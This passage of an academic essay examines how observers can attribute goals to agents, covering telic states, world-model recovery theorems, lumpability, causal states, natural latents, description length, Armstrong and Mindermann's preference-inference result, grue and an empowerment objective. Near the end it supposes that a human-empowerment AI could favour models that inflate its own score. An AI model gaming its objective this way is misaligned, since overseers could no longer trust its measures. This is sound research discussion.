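In an example from *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, someone can walk to a park by any of six routes. If she only cares about reaching the park, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, they split into routes that pass her favourite café and routes that don't. If she tosses a coin to choose between a route of each kind, her chance of coffee is 0.5. Under a goal that ranks plans by the chance of coffee, this plan belongs to a third class, along with every other plan that has the same chance.

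A telic state classifies whole courses of experience, so it isn't a state in the sense used so far. Two people can stand on the same spot in the park and belong to different telic states because only one of them bought coffee on the way. The principle at the start of this section applies the same construction to the state at time T.

Amir and colleagues also describe an agent that acts on its best guess about which telic state it is in. This saves memory because the agent can forget everything that doesn't matter to its goal. But they acknowledge that what it remembers may not be enough to predict what happens next. For example, the walker has to know which corner she has reached, even if all corners are equally good to her.

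### Masha's lunch

If goals determine states in this way, an agent's concepts can't conflict with its values. In 2024 the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argued that people's concepts and values do conflict. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks or feels that she should keep meat and dairy separate. But she still thinks of each day as starting at sunset, treats Shabbat as different from the rest of the week, and asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch. She might choose a different lunch if she asked "spicy or not?" instead. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her former life, because the way she divides up her options still reflects those values.

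Aronowitz contrasts Masha with robots built for hedge mazes. A robot that trims the hedges has to represent their height, one that finds the way out needs only a floor plan, and one that clears the paths has to represent the weight of the obstacles. If a designer chose the best representation for each job, the representations would merely reflect the robots' goals, and someone who saw only the representations could guess which robot had which goal.

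Aronowitz argues that people's divisions also have other sources. In one experiment she cites, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Revising every division whenever one's values changed would also take a lot of effort. She says she knows of no study testing whether past values persist in this way, so Masha's case is a plausible extension of the evidence.

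Masha's explicit evaluation ignores whether a meal mixes meat and dairy, but her planning doesn't, so two descriptions could count as her own. Suppose a friend offers her a cheeseburger. If she accepts it as readily as any other meal she finds equally tasty, the old division affects which options occur to her but not how she ranks them. Aronowitz allows that a narrower notion of caring, limited to active valuing, may be useful. The principle defines outcomes by evaluation, so it needs this narrower notion. But an observer who knew only Masha's evaluation would mispredict her lunches. An observer could make the same mistake about a network trained for one goal and then another, if the network still represents the world in a way that suited the first goal.

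### Recovering a world model from a policy

To apply the principle, an observer has to find out how the agent represents the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that behaviour alone can reveal how a sufficiently capable agent's actions change states. They make these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the effects of actions don't change over time.
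- The agent sees the complete state and doesn't randomise.
- An observer can give the agent goals. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one.
- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

They don't assume that the agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, or that it has any particular architecture.

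The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the robot in the flat succeeds when it tries to go from the hall to the kitchen. The true rate is nine times in ten. The robot starts in the kitchen and can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

- try to leave at once, and later succeed in at most k of ten attempts to go from the hall to the kitchen;
- stay put at first, and later succeed in more than k of ten attempts.

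The first move commits the robot to one of the bets. If k is 8, the chance of more than eight successes is 0.74, so the best robot stays. If k is 9, the chance of at most nine successes is 0.65, so it tries to leave. The observer can infer from the change at 9 that the success rate is about nine in ten. A less capable robot might change its bet slightly too early or too late, which would make the estimate less accurate.

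If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

So the maximum error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth of the goals the agent can handle. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21. If δ is 0, the error for the robot is at most about 0.095 with ten attempts and 0.0095 with a thousand. If the robot is only guaranteed half the best achievable chance of success, these bounds rise by about 40%. For rare events, the possible error can be much larger than the probability, so an imperfect agent may contain little information about them.

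Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals built from 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

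At depth one, where goals are due at the next step, the formula gives no useful bound, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. An agent with such a goal only has to know which action is most likely to achieve it. Suppose staying and going are equally likely to put the robot in the kitchen. Either choice is then optimal, whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99, so an optimal choice can't rule out either number. With longer goals, the agent has to compare the probabilities of different combinations of events, and those comparisons reveal the numbers.

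Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent no longer has to see the complete state, and it may randomise as long as δ is below 1/2. The result fails at 1/2 because a robot that tossed a coin between the two bets would always achieve at least half the best chance of success without knowing anything about the world. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't randomise, choices between two sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks faster, roughly as log n divided by n.

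The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent needs knowledge only for its first move, which is a bet. There is no time limit, so it can then wander at random until it has made enough attempts. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

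### The states come from the observer

Both theorems take the set of states as given, so they recover how states change but not which states to use. If the observer sets goals about rooms, the method recovers the probabilities of moving between rooms. If the observer sets goals about both rooms and battery levels, and the robot can achieve them, the method recovers a finer model. The robot's policy contains both models, and the theorems give no reason to call either one the robot's own.

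If the robot's bets about battery levels are no better than chance, the observer has no evidence that it represents those levels. Such failures could still be informative, because by trying many descriptions, the observer could learn which distinctions the robot can use. But those distinctions may not matter to the robot, which may be able to predict exactly where dust will settle without caring about dust.

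The observer also has to supply the goals, but someone attributing preferences to a learned agent usually doesn't know its goal. The theorem's method recovers how the world works, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues note that the same method recovers the agent's beliefs if it acts almost optimally according to its own world model. Those beliefs would still be about the states the observer chose.

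### Is the principle circular?

On this principle, the agent's evaluation defines the states, and the agent then counts as having preferences over those states. This circularity can be harmless, just as two equations with two unknowns can have a single solution, but behaviour alone leaves far too many solutions. For example, an observer can build a utility function from the policy of Shah's twitching robot. The principle then sorts whole trajectories into two classes, "left, right, right" and "anything else", and the robot is a maximiser relative to them. The same construction works for any other deterministic policy. The observer therefore needs evidence for the evaluation beyond its fit with behaviour, such as a part of the network that changes the agent's choices when researchers edit it.

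*Goals and the Structure of Experience* discusses a related circular problem. If an agent's goal determines what it values, the agent can't use those values to choose the goal. If it relies on preferences about preferences, it needs further preferences to choose those. The paper proposes that some features of a set of telic states are useful whatever the goal. One such feature is that the agent can reach each state through a series of small changes to its policy. Early in a chess game, for instance, a player can't plan as far ahead as checkmate but can work on developing pieces. This might explain why an agent would adopt one goal rather than another, but it doesn't help an observer identify the agent's goal.

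Telic states also depend on a list of possible observations and actions. In an earlier version of *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) concede that this "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining perception and movement. They suggest that goals shape those too, which would make the account circular again at a lower level. The problem is less serious for artificial agents, because engineers usually fix the inputs and outputs before training.

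### Finding only what one looks for

Researchers who train probes on a network usually have to decide beforehand which states to look for. If they train a probe to detect rooms, it won't show them that the network sorts places by how warm they are. Richens and colleagues add that it may be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both. Unsupervised methods don't need a list of states, though someone still has to interpret the features they find.

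Amir and colleagues' experiment with rats has the same limitation. Each rat sniffed an odour and then poked its nose into one of two wells to get sugar water. One well gave a larger or quicker reward than the other, and this changed during the session. Amir and colleagues assumed that a rat's goal was a weighted sum of three differences: large rewards minus small ones, quick rewards minus slow ones, and pokes to the right minus pokes to the left. They found the weights that best fitted each rat's behaviour. The weights on large and quick rewards were higher than for simulated rats that chose at random. This is evidence that the rats cared about size and delay, but the method could not have shown that a rat liked to alternate between the wells, because none of the three differences depends on the order of its pokes.

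Observers can reduce the problem by testing pairs of states. If replacing one final state with another changes the agent's choice while everything else stays the same, the agent evaluates the two states differently, and a description that merges them is too coarse. If the choice doesn't change, the agent might still distinguish the states in an untested situation, so these tests can't prove that it treats them alike.

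### Agents without settled concepts

A rat prefers paths to food when it is hungry and paths to water when it is thirsty, so its telic states change with its needs. Mini and colleagues' maze network also seemed to pursue different goals in different situations. An observer can handle this with a separate description for each situation. But if every history counts as its own situation, the observer can assign the agent a new goal at every moment and so explain any behaviour.

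Some agents may not have classes at all. Ties sort things into classes only if they are transitive, and Thornley's ice-cream eater shows how transitivity can fail. If a lack of preference counted as a tie, pistachio would tie with both kinds of mint, but the two mints would not tie with each other, because the eater prefers one of them.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* runs into the same difficulty when it allows for agents that can't detect small differences. It treats two plans as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a plan with a 0.58 chance is equivalent to one with 0.50 and to one with 0.66, but those two aren't equivalent to each other. One repair puts two plans in the same class only if they compare in the same way with every other plan. But then the plans with 0.50 and 0.58 are in different classes, because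 only 0.58 is within the threshold of 0.66. If every chance of success is possible, each one is in its own class, and the agent's inability to detect small differences no longer simplifies the description.

Circular preferences would also prevent the construction from working. Amir and colleagues attribute the circular preferences reported in human economic choices to chance. People judge their options from samples of experience, and an unrepresentative sample can make the worse option look better. This explanation assumes a stable underlying ranking, so the circles should disappear as the observer averages over more choices, and the explanation fails if an agent's choices keep running in the same circle.

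### When learning changes the concepts

An agent that continues to learn may replace the concepts that define its goal. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If the agent's utility function assigns values to the states of its old model, and the new model has different states, the function no longer defines a goal for the agent.

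De Blanc proposed translating between the old and new models by comparing how they behave. The best translation is the one for which acting and then translating the result comes closest to translating first and then acting. The translation can be probabilistic, so a new state's value is the average value of the old states it translates into, weighted by their probabilities.

This is easy if the new model only adds detail. Suppose the robot discovers that the kitchen light can be on or off, and that this doesn't affect its movements. "Kitchen, light on" and "kitchen, light off" both translate into "kitchen", so both get the value that "kitchen" had.

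Suppose a robot believes that a corridor has two squares, left and right, and gives them values of 0 and 1. It then discovers a third square between them. Assume that the two ends keep their old meanings, and let q be the probability that the middle square translates into "right". In the old model, a step right from the left end leads to the right end, but the robot actually lands in the middle, so the translation works best for this step if q is 1. In the old model, a step left from the right end leads to the left end, but the robot again lands in the middle, so for this step q should be 0. If both errors matter equally, the best compromise is q = 1/2, which gives the middle square a value of 1/2.

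But the robot's original goal could have been to reach the right end or to get away from the left end. These goals were the same when there were only two squares. In the new corridor, the middle square should be worth 0 if the robot wanted to reach the right end, and 1 if it wanted to get away from the left. The translation gives 1/2 either way, because it uses only the old values and the structure of the two models.

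*Goals and the Structure of Experience* discusses a similar problem with experiences that change what people want, such as becoming a parent. It suggests judging such a change by the new set of telic states it would produce. For example, an agent with limited computing power might prefer a simpler set, but that set could leave out something the agent valued before the change.

A claim about what an agent prefers in the distant future should therefore specify whether it uses the agent's present concepts or its later ones. In the corridor, an observer could wait for the robot to discover the middle square and see whether it stops there. The robot's earlier choices between the two ends can't show which goal it had, but its internal workings might. A network that responds to seeing the right-hand wall would probably keep going, while one that responds to no longer seeing the left-hand wall might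 stop in the middle.

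## Can the structure of the world, or simplicity, single out a description?

An observer who can't find out what an agent values might choose a description based on how the world works, since some ways of grouping states make the future easier to predict than others.

### Lumpability

Suppose an observer describes a flat by rooms and wants to predict where a robot's next action will take it. Rooms are enough for this if the probabilities depend only on the present room and the action. Mathematicians call a description with this property lumpable. In symbols, f is lumpable if, for any two fully detailed states s and r in the same class, every action a and every class c,

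P(next class is c | s, a) = P(next class is c | r, a)

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, define lumpability for processes without actions. Such a process is memoryless if its present state is all we need to predict its future, and lumpable if it stays memoryless after we merge some of its states. The formula above adds the action to this definition.

All four descriptions of the two-room robot whose wheels never slip are lumpable:

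- Rooms: staying keeps the robot in the same room, and switching takes it to the other one.
- Number of switches: staying leaves the count unchanged, and switching adds one.
- Full histories: each action adds one entry to the history.
- A single class: the next class is always the same.

A description that records only whether the robot has ever switched is also lumpable. One that records only whether it has switched exactly twice is not, because after a "no" we can't tell whether one more switch will change the answer. So lumpability excludes some descriptions. But the robot that always switches fails when we describe the world by rooms and passes when we describe it by the number of switches, and lumpability gives no reason to prefer either result.

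Lumpability is still useful to a planner. If the description is lumpable and utility depends only on the final class, the planner can choose the best action knowing only the present class and the time. At the last step, the chance of each final class depends only on the present class and the action, so the best action depends only on the present class. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

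Agents' goals don't have to concern lumpable descriptions. For example, a robot may care only about ending up in the kitchen. If it can't move when its battery is flat, the observer has to add the battery level to the room to get a lumpable description.

Some rules for merging states in reinforcement learning do take account of value, but they usually require knowing the reward. One common rule merges two states only if each action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same classes of merged states with the same probabilities. Another merges two states if the best total reward achievable after each action is the same in both. These rules can merge clean and dusty kitchens if the reward is for reaching the kitchen, but not if it is for reaching a clean kitchen. An observer trying to discover the goal would therefore have to assume an answer before using them.

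### Causal states

Lumpability is a test for a description that someone has already proposed. Computational mechanics, a theory of random processes, provides a way to construct one from a series of observations. It sorts the possible pasts into classes called causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2) for all futures

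Rosas and colleagues explain that this is the coarsest way to sort pasts without losing any ability to predict.

For an agent, we can require the probabilities to match for every sequence of future actions. Suppose an observer records a robot's room and actions, and the robot's battery lasts for exactly three switches between rooms. The room alone doesn't determine what will happen if the robot tries to switch. The causal states are the combinations of a room and a number of switches left, so there are eight if the robot can start in either room. They track the battery's remaining charge, even though the observer didn't measure it, and leave out the times of the earlier switches, which don't affect what happens next.

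If we don't consider alternative actions, the causal states depend on the robot's policy. A robot with an unlimited battery might toss a fair coin each minute to decide whether to stay or switch rooms. Whatever it did before, it is equally likely to be in either room next, so there is only one causal state. Such a description is no use for comparing policies, because the comparison needs the same description for every policy.

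The construction removes distinctions that don't help with prediction, so even with alternative actions included, the result depends on what the observer chooses to predict. If the battery never runs out, an observer who wants to predict only the room gets two causal states, one for each room. An observer who also wants to predict the reading on the doorway counter has to distinguish the readings. For an observer who wants to predict the contents of a complete log, every history is a separate causal state.

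### Levels with their own laws

Rosas and colleagues use causal states to find coarse descriptions that one can understand without knowing the details underneath. They compare these descriptions to software. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors.

To make this precise, they take a detailed series X and a coarse series Z computed from it, and ask whether knowing X helps to predict Z. If it doesn't, then

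I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. They call such a level informationally closed.

Rosas and colleagues define causal closure by comparing two ways of sorting pasts into classes. One sorts the pasts of Z and the other sorts the pasts of X, both by what they imply for the future of Z. The level Z is causally closed if the two sets of classes correspond one to one. Rosas and colleagues prove that this requirement is equivalent to informational closure, although it looks stronger. They also show that merging the causal states of X gives closed levels when the merger is lumpable for all starting probabilities. If the observer hasn't measured the whole system, however, closure is only a best guess about what would happen if someone intervened.

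There is some reason to expect agents to have goals at closed levels. Rosas and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water, but easy to heat the water. Coarse interventions like heating are enough to control what happens at a closed level, so an agent with hands or wheels can pursue a goal there without tracking molecules.

But a system usually has many closed levels. The fully detailed level is closed, and so is the level with a single class. A roulette wheel in the robot's flat forms a closed level if its spins are independent, because the positions of the atoms in the flat don't predict the spins better than chance. A quantity that never changes also forms a closed level, since its past predicts its future perfectly.

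Rosas and colleagues reduce the list of descriptions by comparing causal states. Past spins of the roulette wheel predict nothing, so the wheel has only one causal state and counts as equivalent to a description with a single class. Two clocks that always agree count as one level. This matters because the list starts out long. We can sort five states into classes in 52 ways, and ten states in 115,975 ways.

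After these reductions, rooms and the number of switches both remain. Rosas and colleagues can accept this because they want to map everything that happens at every level of a system, but an observer who wants to attribute a goal still has to choose one level.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for features of the world that observers with different concepts can translate into one another's terms. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, which is part of the explanation but isn't itself observed.

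A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

For example, suppose two cameras each show which room the robot is in, along with specks of unrelated noise. The room is a natural latent because either picture is enough to identify it, and once we know it, one picture doesn't help us predict the specks in the other. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas, which we can measure in any sizeable chunk of it.

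They prove that if Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's determines Alice's. Under mediation, Bob's variable must contain everything the two pictures have in common. That includes Alice's variable, because it can be worked out from either picture. If both variables are natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in their labels.

Alice can guarantee a translation only if her variable satisfies the redundancy condition, which requires that each picture alone determine it. Bob could use either picture itself as his latent variable, since both trivially satisfy mediation, and Alice's variable must be a function of his in either case.

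Unlike lumpability, requiring both mediation and redundancy can select a single description, because at most one description passes for any given pair of observables, apart from relabelling. With the two cameras, "room and battery level" fails redundancy if only one camera shows the robot's battery light. If both cameras show the light, "room" fails mediation, because both pictures still depend on the battery level once the room is known.

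But the natural latent depends on the observables. If we replace the cameras with two counters that always agree, the natural latent is the number of switches. If we replace them with two complete logbooks, it is the full history, which is the description under which every policy maximises something. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂.

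There may also be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some shared quantity and are independent once we know it. In practice, most interesting cases are approximate. For example, suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips of the same coin. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first.

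The theorems still hold approximately in such cases, but part of the theory is unfinished. An online version of *Natural Latents* announced a proof that if an approximate natural latent of a looser, random kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind. An update withdrew the claim because the proof had a fatal flaw.

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different minds often arrive at similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide the world in much the same way as the adults who teach them. Researchers have found many familiar human concepts inside neural networks, and have successfully joined parts of separately trained networks. This evidence makes it more plausible that a learned agent could represent rooms or temperatures roughly as people do.

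But an agent can represent something without caring about it, and people also care about facts that nothing else records. A gambler may want the top card of a shuffled deck to be an ace, although nothing else in the room shows which card it is.

### The length of an account

If several descriptions remain, the observer could choose the one that allows the shortest account of the agent's behaviour. *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, a page of notes on this approach, explains that the length to minimise is the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model, and likens the model's length to a penalty for complexity.

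The two-room robot shows how much a goal can save. If it makes ten moves and its choices can depend on its history, there is one choice at the start, two after the first move, four after the second, and so on:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

Each choice is to stay or switch, so listing all 1,023 choices takes 1,023 bits. If the robot maximises its chance of ending up in a preferred room, one bit identifies that room. This preference fixes the last 512 choices but, as in the two-move case, leaves the 511 earlier ones free, so we still have to list those. We can describe the whole policy in 1 + 511 = 512 bits, about half the length of the full list.

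The chance that a policy passes by accident also falls quickly as the number of moves grows. With two moves, half of all policies maximise being in one of the rooms, if we allow ties. With ten moves, 2⁵¹² of the 2¹⁰²³ policies do, which is fewer than one in 10¹⁵³.

Shah's construction always gives a utility function over full histories, but for most policies that function is about as long as the list of choices. There are 2¹⁰²³ policies, and each needs a different utility function if the function is to fix every choice. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹³ bit strings are shorter than 1,013 bits, so fewer than one policy in a thousand can have a utility function that short.

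This is a good reason to reject most utility functions over histories, but not to attribute a goal whenever behaviour is simple. For example, suppose a robot stays if it is in room 0 and switches if it is in room 1. That rule takes two bits, one for each room, and fixes all 1,023 choices. "It wants to be in room 0" takes one bit but leaves 511 choices open, so the rule is the shorter complete account.

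A goal is a more compact description of behaviour when it explains what an agent does in many different places. Suppose a robot finds the kitchen in flat after flat, and each flat has ten junctions where it can turn left or right. A list of its turns grows by ten bits per flat. If the goal and a planning procedure together take 400 bits to describe, and the observer already has the floor plans, this description is shorter than the list from the 41st flat onwards.

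But these lengths depend on how we write things down. The notes on minimum description length question the principle partly because someone has to choose a code for the models.

### Utility as a code for outcomes

John Wentworth has found another link between utility and description length, which concerns the length of a description of the world, not of the agent's behaviour. An efficient code gives shorter names to likelier outcomes, so an outcome with probability q gets a name of log₂(1/q) bits. Given a utility function u over finitely many outcomes, we can define an imaginary probability for each outcome x:

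M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The name of x is then log₂ Z − u(x) bits long. The average length under a policy is

log₂ Z − E[u]

So the policy that maximises expected utility also minimises the average length of the outcome's description in this code.

For the robot with slipping wheels, let the kitchen be worth 1 and the hall 0. Z is 2 + 1 = 3, so M gives the kitchen a probability of 2/3 and the hall 1/3. Their names are 0.585 and 1.585 bits long. The kitchen-seeking robot, which succeeds 99% of the time, averages 0.595 bits, and the robot that never moves averages 1.585. These averages differ by 0.99, which equals the difference in expected utility.

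Wentworth splits the average length into the entropy of the outcome, which measures how unpredictable it is, and a second part, which measures how far the real probabilities are from those in M. For the kitchen-seeker, these are 0.081 and 0.514 bits. If the robot ended up in the kitchen exactly two thirds of the time, the second part would be zero, but the outcome would be so unpredictable that the average length would rise to 0.918 bits. A maximiser therefore balances predictability against resemblance to M.

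This gives a meaning to "steering the world towards a target", where M is the target. But we can convert any utility function over finitely many outcomes this way, including one that rewards a single sequence of twitches. The code for that function gives "left, right, right" a short description and everything else a longer one, so the twitching robot produces the trajectory with the shortest description. We can also double all the utilities, which changes M but not which policy is best. So we can use the result to translate goals into codes, but not to determine which outcomes a goal should be about.

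### Simplicity and irrational agents

So far we have mostly considered agents that choose the best action for their goal. People and many learned agents often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, whether simplicity can separate what such an agent wants from its mistakes.

They represent an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is any rule for turning rewards into policies, so it contains all the agent's biases as well as its skill. The observer knows the complete policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

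Any reward function R is compatible with the agent's policy π, because there is a planner p that produces π whatever the reward is. Evidence about behaviour therefore does not constrain R unless we make some assumption about p.

Simplicity seems like an obvious assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy and are easy to construct:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
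| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other |

Here the complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Given a program for any pair that fits, a few extra lines of code can run the planner on the reward to produce π, and a few more can turn π into any of the pairs in the table. If the simplest pair that fits takes 10,000 bits and the extra code takes 50, each pair in the table takes at most 10,050, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

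A pair that matches people's own judgements about their preferences and mistakes is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for a product. In one experiment, the number was the last digits of their social security number. An accurate account would have to specify the bias's strength for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable pair.

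Their point about opposites doesn't depend on that conjecture. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function R as p would respond to −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and describing −p and −R takes only a little more code than describing p and R. If a robot goes to the kitchen, "it wants the kitchen and plans well" and "it wants to avoid the kitchen and plans as badly as possible" are almost equally simple explanations.

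Watching the robot in more flats wouldn't help, because the two pairs imply the same behaviour everywhere. The problem therefore differs from an ordinary lack of evidence, such as never having seen the robot choose between the hall and the cellar.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that because people regularly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would still make it possible to infer people's preferences. McGregor and colleagues also found that many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour, but they regard this as a strength of their framework. In their view, an observer chooses both whether to treat a system as an agent and how to do so.

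The theorem matters less to someone who only wants to predict behaviour, because all the pairs that fit a policy predict the same actions, and simplicity can still help to fill in parts of the policy that the observer hasn't seen. The differences between the pairs matter to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to humans. For example, an assistant that assumed people plan as badly as possible would work against everything they tried to do.

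The definition of a future-state maximiser avoids the problem by assuming that the agent's policy is the best available for its goal. This excludes the planner that always does badly. Requiring a non-constant utility function excludes the reward of zero, and a description that covers only final rooms excludes rewards for particular actions. But under these restrictions, a clumsy robot that wants to be in the kitchen and always ends up in the hall counts as a maximiser of being in the hall.

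The theorem is also limited to evidence from behaviour. If researchers edit the value a network assigns to a route and the network then takes a different route, that is evidence against a planner that ignores values. It doesn't settle the sign of the reward, since maximising a reward is equivalent to minimising its negative. In practice we say that a program prefers whatever its selection rule favours, which is also a normative assumption, although an easy one to accept for a machine.

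### Grue

Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language where the program for the correct planner and reward is the single symbol 0, and all other pairs need very long programs. Their results apply only to languages that can express operations such as "take the maximum" or "change the sign" briefly. Switching between two languages changes program lengths by a limited amount, but that limit can be as large as we like, depending on the languages. For the ten-move robot, a difference of 1,022 bits would be enough to make any chosen policy the simplest.

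The philosopher Nelson Goodman published a version of this problem in 1955. He called something "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Before that date, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined afterwards.

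Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. He used a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

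The same thing can happen with goals. Let "kall" mean the kitchen before 2030 and the hall from then on, and let "hitchen" mean the hall before 2030 and the kitchen from then on. A robot that always goes to the kitchen before 2030 may want to be in the kitchen or in the kall. The kitchen is the simpler goal in English, but the kall is simpler in a language whose basic words are "kall" and "hitchen", because "kitchen" has a longer definition there.

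More observations before 2030 don't remove this dependence, because none of them favours either the kitchen or the kall. Enough data usually makes the difference between two languages small compared with the evidence, but here the choice between them depends entirely on the language. An experimenter who controls the robot's clock could get evidence by setting it to 2031, but the observer could then define another word whose meaning changes under some untested condition.

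### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that "green" is better than "grue", whatever language anyone speaks. On his view, some properties, such as the mass and charge of particles, are perfectly natural, and things that share one resemble each other in a real respect. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

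Lewis applied this to the attribution of desires. When someone's behaviour fits several interpretations, he thought we should prefer those with more natural contents. For example, we should say that a person wants a long life, not that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

If Lewis is right, the observer has a principled reason to choose one language over another. The kitchen is more natural than the kall because the kall's definition contains both rooms and a date. But a kitchen is far from perfectly natural, since a definition in terms of particles would be enormous and would have to cover ovens, sinks and what people use them for. If the kitchen happens to be the lowest room in the flat, "be as low as possible" is a much more natural goal that fits the robot's behaviour equally well. Lewis's ranking would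 favour that goal even for a robot trained to cook.

It is also unclear why a learned agent's goals should follow this ranking, even if naturalness determines which distinctions are real. The maze agents that detected a yellow line through the green channel of an image relied on a distinction that comes from the format of digital images. A high value in the green channel has no special importance in physics, but the network could read it directly from its input.

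Lewis's proposal can also conflict with the principles based on prediction. The exact position of one air molecule is close to perfectly natural, but it doesn't form a closed level, because the molecule's collisions depend on the positions of the others. Temperature is useful for prediction but much less natural in Lewis's sense.

### Deriving goals from states

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to avoid choosing goals by deriving them from the states. They propose an AI system that protects people's power to achieve whatever they might want, without trying to find out what they actually want. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. If someone can choose freely among k goals and be certain of achieving the chosen one, their power is log₂ k bits.

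This measure depends on the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list may distort the result, because it may divide some goals into many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate it. In an appendix, they suggest making the list a function of the state space. In the simplest version, each state is one goal. If a person can always reach the next state they choose, and we ignore discounting for delay, their power in state s follows from

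2^I(s) = 1 + Σ 2^I(s′)

where I(s) is their power in bits and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The 1 stands for the state they are already in.

Nobody now has to list the goals separately, but the results depend on how finely the model divides the states. Suppose the AI system can unlock either the kitchen or the garden for someone in a hallway, and going through the door ends the episode. Model A distinguishes four chairs in the kitchen but treats the garden as one state. Model B distinguishes 16 places in the garden but treats the kitchen as one state.

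| Door unlocked | Power under model A | Power under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Garden | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits |

If nothing else matters, the system would favour the kitchen under model A and the garden under model B. The person has the same options in both cases.

The formula can also turn goals about states into goals about histories. If different paths can lead to the same state, Heitzig and Potham interpret each goal as a possible continuation of the trajectory. Consider a person who moves twice between two rooms. If the state includes the time, there are five states: one at the start, two after the first move and two after the second. But the formula gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, because it counts each final room once for every route that leads there. It therefore assigns the person extra power for having two routes to the same room,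 even if they don't care which one they take.

Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor choice of the model's level of detail could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and so lead to wishful thinking. A system that scores well by increasing human power would benefit from a model that draws many distinctions among the options the system can easily provide and few among the options it takes away.

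## Can rationality, training or our own purposes settle the description?

Decision theorists face an older version of the same problem. People's choices sometimes look inconsistent until someone describes the options in more detail, and philosophers disagree about how much detail is legitimate. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) examines at length John Broome's example of a man called Maurice.

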